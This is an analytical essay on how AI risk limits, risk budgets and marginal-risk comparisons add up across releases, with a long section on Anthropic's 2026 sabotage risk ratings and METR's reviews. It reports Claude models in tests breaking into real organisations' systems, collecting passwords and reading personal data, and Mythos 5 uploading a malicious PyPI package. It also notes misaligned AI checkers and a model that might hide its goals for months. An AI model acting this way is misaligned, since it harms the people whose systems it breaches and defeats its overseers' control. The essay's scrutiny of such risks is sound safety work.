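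Most industries limit the risk per unit of activity instead. If 10,000 aircraft were in the air at any moment, aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours would allow about one catastrophe every 11 years, and doubling the number of aircraft would halve that interval. An airline's total allowance grows only if it flies more, but an AI company under a per-release limit could get ten times the allowance by splitting one large improvement into ten releases.

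Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a limit should be stricter if it covers a shorter period or fewer kinds of accident, because it then covers a smaller part of the total risk. For example, the US aerospace industry used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure during a rocket launch. It replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The old limits added up to 90 in a million, so the overall standard hardly changed.

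For AI, they suggest that a 12-month period might suit companies' yearly planning, but point out that a terrorist might take several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help. A yearly limit could leave out such an attack. If the regulator uses a longer period, though, many more releases will happen before anyone knows how the first ones turned out.

Koessler and colleagues don't want a risk limit alone to decide releases, because they think current estimates are too unreliable and a strict limit would encourage companies to produce artificially low ones. To make manipulation harder, they suggest asking different assessors about each stage of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the final figure. For now, they would mainly use risk limits to help decide which model capabilities should trigger extra safeguards, because capabilities are easier to test.

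*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes capability thresholds as the most common way for developers to decide what risk is acceptable. A company that finds a model below its threshold can release it without stating any probability of failure. This is sensible for a single release, but it leaves a regulator without the numbers needed to calculate the total risk of 60 such releases.

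### Spending the budget

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting the overall limit, which it calls a risk "budget", per unit of time. Its example is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If years were independent, a 10% yearly risk would produce a 65% chance of at least one such attack in ten years. A yearly limit stops a company from gaining anything by splitting its releases, but it doesn't limit the total risk over the long run.

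A developer would divide its risk budget among capabilities. If it wanted to improve its models' programming, for instance, it might allow more risk from cyberattacks and less from other sources. It would then set measurable targets for each kind of risk. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, may need a certain level of protection against theft to keep the yearly chance of large economic damage below 1%. If the developer couldn't provide that protection, it would have to pause development.

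A company could divide its budget among releases in the same way, but it would have to include the models already in use. If it released a model every month and kept each in service for three years, it would eventually have 36 in use at once. With a budget of 1% a year, each model could have only 0.028%. If the company divided the 1% among only the 12 models released that year, each would get 0.083%, and the 36 models together could use three times the budget.

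*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a principle from other industries that might help, under which a company may accept a new risk if it reduces risk elsewhere by at least as much. An AI company could make room in its risk budget by withdrawing an old model or improving its safeguards. This works only if the change reduces the danger, so the company can't recover that part of its budget if attackers have already stolen a copy of the model.

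The paper also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin in case tests underestimate a model or people get around its safeguards. Developers often leave this margin out of their frameworks. A margin on each estimate would carry over to the sum, so halving every limit would halve the bound on the total. But if one mistake made every estimate ten times too low, a twofold margin would still leave the total five times too high.

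Another problem is whether the risk budget covers one developer or all of them. Campos and colleagues define the limit as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. They think regulators should set it through a democratic process, and recommend that each developer state its own limit until then. Ten developers with separate limits of 1% a year could create a total risk of up to 10% a year, even if each stayed within its limit. Campos and colleagues still prefer this to no stated limit, because without one the risk can keep growing as capabilities improve, and outsiders can't tell how much risk a developer is accepting.

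### Judging each model against those already released

Companies often assess a model's *marginal risk*, which is how much it raises risk above some baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) think this is generally sensible, because it shows what difference the model makes and is easier to measure than total risk. Koessler and colleagues add that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

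The result depends heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology available in 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently state which one they use. With a post-AI baseline, each model can look nearly harmless even as the total risk becomes unacceptable.

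For example, suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack would be 1% without modern AI, and each of 60 releases raises it by half a percentage point. A company that rejects any model that adds more than one point to the existing risk would approve all 60, and the yearly chance would reach 31%. If the company instead measured the increase from the 1% baseline, the same limit would stop it after the second release.

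A regulator can still calculate the total from post-AI figures. Each one measures the increase from the previous situation to the next, so the 60 figures add up to 30 points. With pre-AI figures, she needs only the last one, because each already includes the effect of earlier releases. The 60 figures would be 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 30, and adding them up would give a meaningless 915 points.

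The post-AI sum works only if companies report numbers. If they describe each half-point increase as "no meaningful increase", the sum will count all 60 increases as zero. It also requires reports from every developer, because each company's baseline includes its competitors' models.

The blog post *marginal risk is bs* argues that a company can always make its marginal risk look acceptable by taking smaller steps. A company that may not add five points of risk at once can add half a point in each of ten releases. The post suggests that limiting how fast the risk may rise would make more sense, but points out that the increases from several developers add up. If ten companies each add one point a month, the total rises by ten points a month.

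### Why companies compare themselves with competitors

In October 2025, the safety frameworks of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Williams and colleagues explain that a company might use such a clause to weaken its safeguards after a competitor released a similar model with weaker safeguards.

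Anthropic argued at the time that the extra risk would be small if another developer had already passed the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It promised to press for US regulation in that situation. OpenAI argued that its own safeguards could reduce the risk less if a competitor was careless. It promised to weaken them only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, to announce the change, and to stay more protective than the competitor. The other companies gave no detailed reasons. Williams and colleagues suggest that the time and money safeguards require may also matter, since competitors might not spend them.

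The argument is strongest when attackers need only one model. Suppose two companies have models that are equally useful to hackers, and either model alone would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by two percentage points. Both together would also raise it by two points, because a hacker who has one gains nothing from the other. Each company can then truthfully say that strengthening its own safeguards would not reduce the risk, and a regulator who asked each one only about its marginal risk would be told it was zero. But if both companies strengthened their safeguards, the risk would fall by two points.

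Meta's framework had a particularly weak test of this kind, treating a risk as critical only if the harmful scenario wouldn't occur without "this particular model". Under a literal reading, neither model in the example would meet that description once the other was available.

For other harms, a competitor's carelessness is a poor excuse. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, the number of people harmed depends on how many use it, so a second careless company adds to the harm. Two models with slightly different abilities may also be more dangerous together than either is alone. Koessler and colleagues limit their case for marginal risk to existing dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. When AI creates a new danger, such as a system that escapes human control, there is no earlier level of risk to subtract.

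Even where the argument is valid, a company may not be able to check that it applies. It would have to establish what the competitor's model can do, whether that model's safeguards are weaker, and how much the total risk would change. Companies find it hard to establish what even their own models can do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it was still trying to determine whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company that overestimates a rival's model, or overlooks some of its safeguards, could weaken its own safeguards unnecessarily. Competitors that used the same rule might then weaken theirs too.

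Such a decline could be sudden, if one careless release led several companies to weaken their safeguards at once, or so gradual that nobody noticed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep". Williams and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its rules because a competitor had killed more people. European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing one, so the comparison can't push standards down.

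A small marginal risk can be a sign that the total risk is very high. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* imagines three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. The first to build one has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. With one developer, the chance of catastrophe is 72%. A second raises it to 86.4% and a third to 89.3%. The third adds less than three percentage points only because the other two have already made catastrophe likely. If each developer instead created an independent 1% risk, the third would add 0.98 percentage points, almost as much as the first.

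The developers' risks might also be related, since they all use similar technology. If one flaw would make all three systems fail, the second and third developers would add nothing to the chance of catastrophe, and withdrawing any one system would not reduce it. A regulator would have to get all three to fix the flaw, which is hard to do under a rule based only on the difference each developer's own model makes.

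## Anthropic's risk reports and the incidents of 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has assessed the same kind of danger several times as its models have changed. Its reports are the closest real counterpart to the hundred estimates of 1%, except that Anthropic gives its ratings in words. A failure here means what Anthropic calls *sabotage*, in which a model acts on its own in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by hiding a weakness in important software for a future model to exploit. This excludes harm that people deliberately use a model to cause.

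### From "very low" to "low"

The series began with a practice run. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the models in use in the summer of 2025. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. In April Anthropic published an update on Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, and in August Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered misalignment along with other dangers. (A *misaligned* model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.)

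| | Models judged | Rating | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Mainly Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible | The model probably has no consistent dangerous goals and can't reliably carry out complex sabotage unnoticed |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | It resembles earlier models that gave no cause for alarm, tests found no dangerous goals, and it is very unlikely to be able to hide them |
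| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Monitoring and testing have improved, and the errors found in the company's own processes matter little at this level of capability |
| August 2026 | Mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low | Severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds |

None of these ratings comes with a percentage. The case for Opus 4.6 does include numbers, but they measure other things. For example, Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, score each training environment from 0 to 100 for how much it might encourage a model to seek power. These scores are not probabilities, and none of the environments it managed to score got more than 18.

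Anthropic admits that its case for Opus 4.6 is weaker against a model that becomes dangerous only in a narrow set of situations. For that possibility, it relies more on monitoring and on the model's limited ability to reason covertly or carry out long plans.

In June, Anthropic (2026) described the alignment risk of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as "low" in the summary of their system card, the document that accompanies a new model, but as "very low" in the main text. It corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. Seven weeks later, it rated the risk from misalignment "low". Nobody outside the company can tell whether "low" means twice as much risk as "very low" or a hundred times as much.

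According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had Claude review the draft report, and Claude wrote that senior people at the company had argued on both sides of the August change. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it was uncertain.

Strigini's bound from certified software shows how this can be reasonable. Suppose an assessor is 99.9% confident that the chance of sabotage is at most 0.01%, and thinks it could be as high as 10% if she is wrong. Her overall estimate is then at most 0.02%. If her confidence falls to 99%, that limit rises to 0.11%, even though she still claims a risk of at most 0.01%. A reader who sees only that the rating changed from "very low" to "low" can't tell whether the company thinks the model is more dangerous or has less confidence in its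 own reasoning.

Later system cards included figures for how much AI progress had sped up, not to be confused with probabilities of catastrophe. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi cites a speedup of at least 1.5 times from the Claude Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 times from the card for a Haiku model.

### Why a regulator can't add or score the ratings

If one reader takes "very low" to mean a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per model and another takes it to mean 1 in 100, the first expects 0.001 failures over ten models and the second expects 0.1. Both readings are consistent with Anthropic's wording, because Anthropic hasn't said which probability it means.

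Even if the ratings were percentages, a regulator couldn't simply add them up, because there isn't one rating per release. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic meant the pilot rating to cover Opus 4 and 4.1, and argued that it also applied to future models within a stated scope. In February 2026 the company assessed sabotage both in the report on Opus 4.6 and in a broader *Risk Report* (2026). Adding one number from each document would count some models twice and miss others.

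The event being rated may also have changed. By August, Anthropic was rating "misalignment in high-stakes settings", and one supporting claim concerned deliberately engineered misalignment. Anthropic had also rewritten its threshold for novel weapons. According to The Next Web, the threshold now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts instead of those that can "significantly help" attackers.

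The ratings are also hard to score. A Brier score needs a probability and an outcome, but Anthropic's ratings are words, and its definition of sabotage sets no deadline. If a model plants a flaw that contributes to a disaster in 2031, nobody will know until then that its rating was wrong. If nothing happens, "very low" and "low" will look equally accurate, and if something does, the company can point out that it never called the risk negligible.

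A regulator could still test whether the ratings rank models correctly. If models rated "low" caused more trouble than those rated "very low", the ratings would carry some information, like the Wisconsin scores that ranked pupils correctly but gave the wrong probabilities. With so few ratings and no known catastrophe, that test would take a very long time.

Vague words also make it hard to check the reasoning within a single report. In August, Anthropic concluded that severe, pervasive misalignment was "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. In four supporting claims, it called this unlikely twice and somewhat unlikely twice. The conclusion can be stronger than any single claim only if the claims rest on separate evidence.

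To see how much this matters, let "unlikely" mean 20% and "somewhat unlikely" mean 35%, and suppose that someone with no evidence would give even odds. If the four lines of evidence are independent, given whether the model is misaligned, we can multiply their odds:

(0.20/0.80)² × (0.35/0.65)² = 0.018,

which is a probability of about 1.8%. If all four depend on the same observation, such as the lack of warning signs in earlier models, the answer stays near 20%. The report goes on to say that harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If that means 65%, the chance of unmitigated misalignment is 0.6% in the first case and 7% in the second. These percentages are invented, but the same words fit both results.

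### METR's review of the research section

The February *Risk Report* also assessed the risk of a catastrophe caused by a model that automates research and development in any field. Anthropic called this risk very low for Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. METR reviewed the section with access to some non-public material and judged that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion.

Much of METR's criticism concerned an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and it was poorly framed. METR had also found in its own research that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before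 automating all of it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone, but by the time it wrote its review, it had test results showing what Opus 4.6 couldn't do, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. In van Fraassen's terms, the judgement looked vindicated but hadn't been shown to be reasonable. A company can get several such judgements right before its method produces a wrong one.

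Anthropic planned changes to the report in response. METR reviewed them in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

METR had much better access for the August version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

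Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. thezvi gives the range of their estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of the conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

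Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The researchers who saw that evidence thought much of it could be interpreted in several ways. A regulator can use the published conclusion as one assessor's opinion, but she can't tell whether she would have reached it herself.

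### What a breach during a test reveals

Anthropic attributed its August change to disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It had described three incidents of its own on 30 July. The Next Web links the change to other disclosures across the industry, including OpenAI's disclosure that two more of its models had escaped their tests. On 9 September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth Anthropic incident.

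In all four incidents, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems while trying to complete a test. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the sessions involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one, an early model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more passwords, changed system settings and read someone's personal information.

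None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so the number of failures is still zero, but a breach can change the probability of a failure. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a dangerous model is five times as likely as a harmless one to commit such a breach. After the breach, she should raise her estimate to 4.8%.

How far she should go depends on why the model did it. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration and played down the idea that the models had misaligned goals. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces a critic's list of complaints that includes the letter and notes that the company later retracted it.

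Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software. It repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, but Anthropic found clear evidence in its surroundings that it wasn't. In a follow-up experiment, the company's researchers edited the transcript to make it plainer that the environment was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked, which gives reason to doubt that its belief in a simulation explains the breach. If it had stopped, the breach would have been mainly evidence about how the test was configured.

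Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks, coordinated with other agents or tried to escape oversight. This makes a secret plan less likely, but sabotage as Anthropic describes it doesn't require one. It also includes fairly innocent mistakes that models make when the stakes are high.

Anthropic treated its own warning sign more cautiously than NASA's managers treated the Shuttle's eroded rubber rings, which they took as proof of a safety margin. Anthropic raised its risk rating and suspended some evaluations and riskier training environments.

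Such incidents would be more informative if companies estimated their probability beforehand. If Anthropic had stated a 2% chance that any test would lead to a breach that year, the breaches would have immediately counted as evidence against that estimate. A regulator would still need to know how often breaches lead to catastrophes, but would learn within a year whether the company understood how its models behave.

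### News that came after the next judgement

The fourth breach happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic rated that model's sabotage risk in February, having found no evidence of dangerous goals. The company didn't discover the breach until August.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, but it missed a set that should have been included. The company noticed the gap while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial scan that flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The second search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. The four don't include an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5.

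Dawid's calibration theorem covers only outcomes that the judge learns. In the seven months before Anthropic found the January breach, it rated Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, so it could not take the breach into account in either rating.

Some ratings have the opposite problem, because they use evidence from after the release. Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 report after launching the model. METR (2026) agreed with the rating, but would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Using such evidence is sensible when deciding whether to leave a model in use, but it would be misleading in a record of predictions, because part of the outcome was already known.

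### One switch, one partner, one family of models

The largest common cause of failure documented in these reports involved a separate danger, the use of models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests, but The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 they didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors gave feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

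The cause was a single setting meant for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic never reached a reviewer. Each new model available on those platforms had the same gap. Someone who judged the models one at a time and treated the classifiers as a separate safeguard for each would have made the same mistake for every model.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. The company's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The failure of a shared safeguard therefore seems to have caused no disaster, although the search relied on one model to detect dangerous conversations.

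Anthropic has since changed its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", because the original assessment hadn't considered the contractor platforms. Anyone scoring the company's ratings should use the original one. Otherwise Anthropic could improve its record by revising old ratings whenever it learned something new.

The company also concluded that other, similar gaps had become more likely. This is an example of Harrison's argument, since finding a mistake in one judgement gave Anthropic a reason to trust its others less, including those about unrelated systems.

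Similarity to earlier models creates another link. Anthropic argued that people had used Opus 4.5 widely enough to reveal any dangerous goals, and that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to be safe too. The August report uses experience with earlier models in the same way. Anthropic says the argument requires a similar predecessor that isn't dramatically less capable, and that the argument can't show that all future models will be safe. It also considers the possibility that a model could be patient enough to behave well for months after its release, but thinks this is very unlikely at present.

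If Opus 4.5 did have a hidden flaw, the reassurance about Opus 4.6 would no longer hold. Suppose five successive models each have a 1% chance of failure, which includes a 0.8% chance of a shared flaw that would make all five fail. The expected number of failures is 0.05, the same as for independent models. The chance of at least one failure is 1.8%, compared with 4.9% for independent models, but if any model fails, there is a 44% chance that all five do.

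Faster progress would weaken the argument from similarity. If models improve twice as fast and the company releases them just as often, each will differ twice as much from the one before. METR's finding about the pace of development is therefore relevant to the misalignment ratings too, although it comes from a review of a different risk.

The four breaches also shared a cause, because one outside partner built all the tests and its error put the models online. Treating the breaches as four independent signs of misalignment would therefore exaggerate the evidence. But the error only gave the models the opportunity to attack, and each model still had to act on it. If several developers used the same partner, one bad configuration could cause incidents at all of them within weeks, and an observer might mistake this for a sudden change in AI models everywhere.

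Outside reviewers may share Anthropic's blind spots. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal August report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither. thezvi summarises METR as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low. A reviewer who sees only the company's report can find bad reasoning in it, but is unlikely to find a contractor platform that it doesn't mention.

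Using Claude to check Claude makes this worse. Claude models helped score the training environments, search the transcripts and review the August report. The review was useful, and Anthropic accepted its criticism that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified. But IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic admitted, in its filing for a stock-market listing, that AI systems assigned to assess other models had behaved in misaligned ways. If the checker has the same flaw as the model it checks, a second reassuring result may add little evidence to the first.

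### The models a company holds back

A developer that withholds its most dangerous models will have fewer failures, which is the purpose of a safety judgement. But the failure count then covers only the models that passed, and nobody learns whether the withheld models would have failed.

Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company explains that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi speculates that Model 2 might have been too specialised for the public, or too dangerous. Anthropic's own explanation does not support counting it as a model that failed a safety judgement.

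Model 2 should also be counted. Anthropic used it heavily for programming and other work inside the company, and the sabotage ratings cover internal use. If a release means putting a model into use after a safety judgement, Model 2 was released, even though the public couldn't buy it. It had not gone through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a public launch.

Selection is clearer in two other cases. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in a reply reproduced by thezvi that the company had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cybersecurity safeguards. Until then it offered them only to selected partners. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities.

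Estimates that are right on average can also be too low for the models a company chooses to release. Suppose 100 candidate models each have a 2% chance of failure, but imperfect tests lead a company to estimate 1% for half of them and 3% for the other half. The estimates add up to two expected failures, which is correct. The company then releases only the 50 models with the lower estimate, which are the ones whose risk it underestimated. It expects 0.5 failures among them, but the correct figure is one.

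A judge who knew how unreliable the tests were would have estimated 2% for every model and avoided the problem. A regulator can look for this problem by asking for the estimates on all candidates, including rejected ones, and the reason for each rejection. She still won't know whether the rejected models would have failed, but she can check whether the company stated its estimates before deciding which models to release.

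### Numerical forecasts from language models

The Forecasting Research Institute's AIRO dashboard records numerical forecasts, which the institute repeats over time using an ensemble of language models. Unlike vague terms such as "very low", these forecasts can be scored when the answers become known, and they can be added up if the questions cover separate events.

If an ensemble forecasts the same event every day for a year, it makes 365 forecasts, but there is only one outcome to check them against. The daily forecasts can show how quickly its estimates change after news, but not whether events it gives a 1% chance happen 1% of the time. Testing that requires many different questions, and their answers should not all depend on the same development in AI.

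The language models in an ensemble are also unlikely to be independent judges. They probably learned from much of the same text, and may therefore misjudge the same things. If n models are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of

n/[1 + (n − 1)r]

independent judges. With r = 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8 independent judges, and even a thousand are worth fewer than two. With r = 0.1, ten are worth 5.3.

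Agreement between the models can't reveal the correlation, because they would also agree if they all made the same mistake. Models from several developers may share fewer mistakes than Barrett and colleagues' 50 copies of one model. The institute could investigate how much this helps by checking how often the models err in the same direction on questions with known answers.
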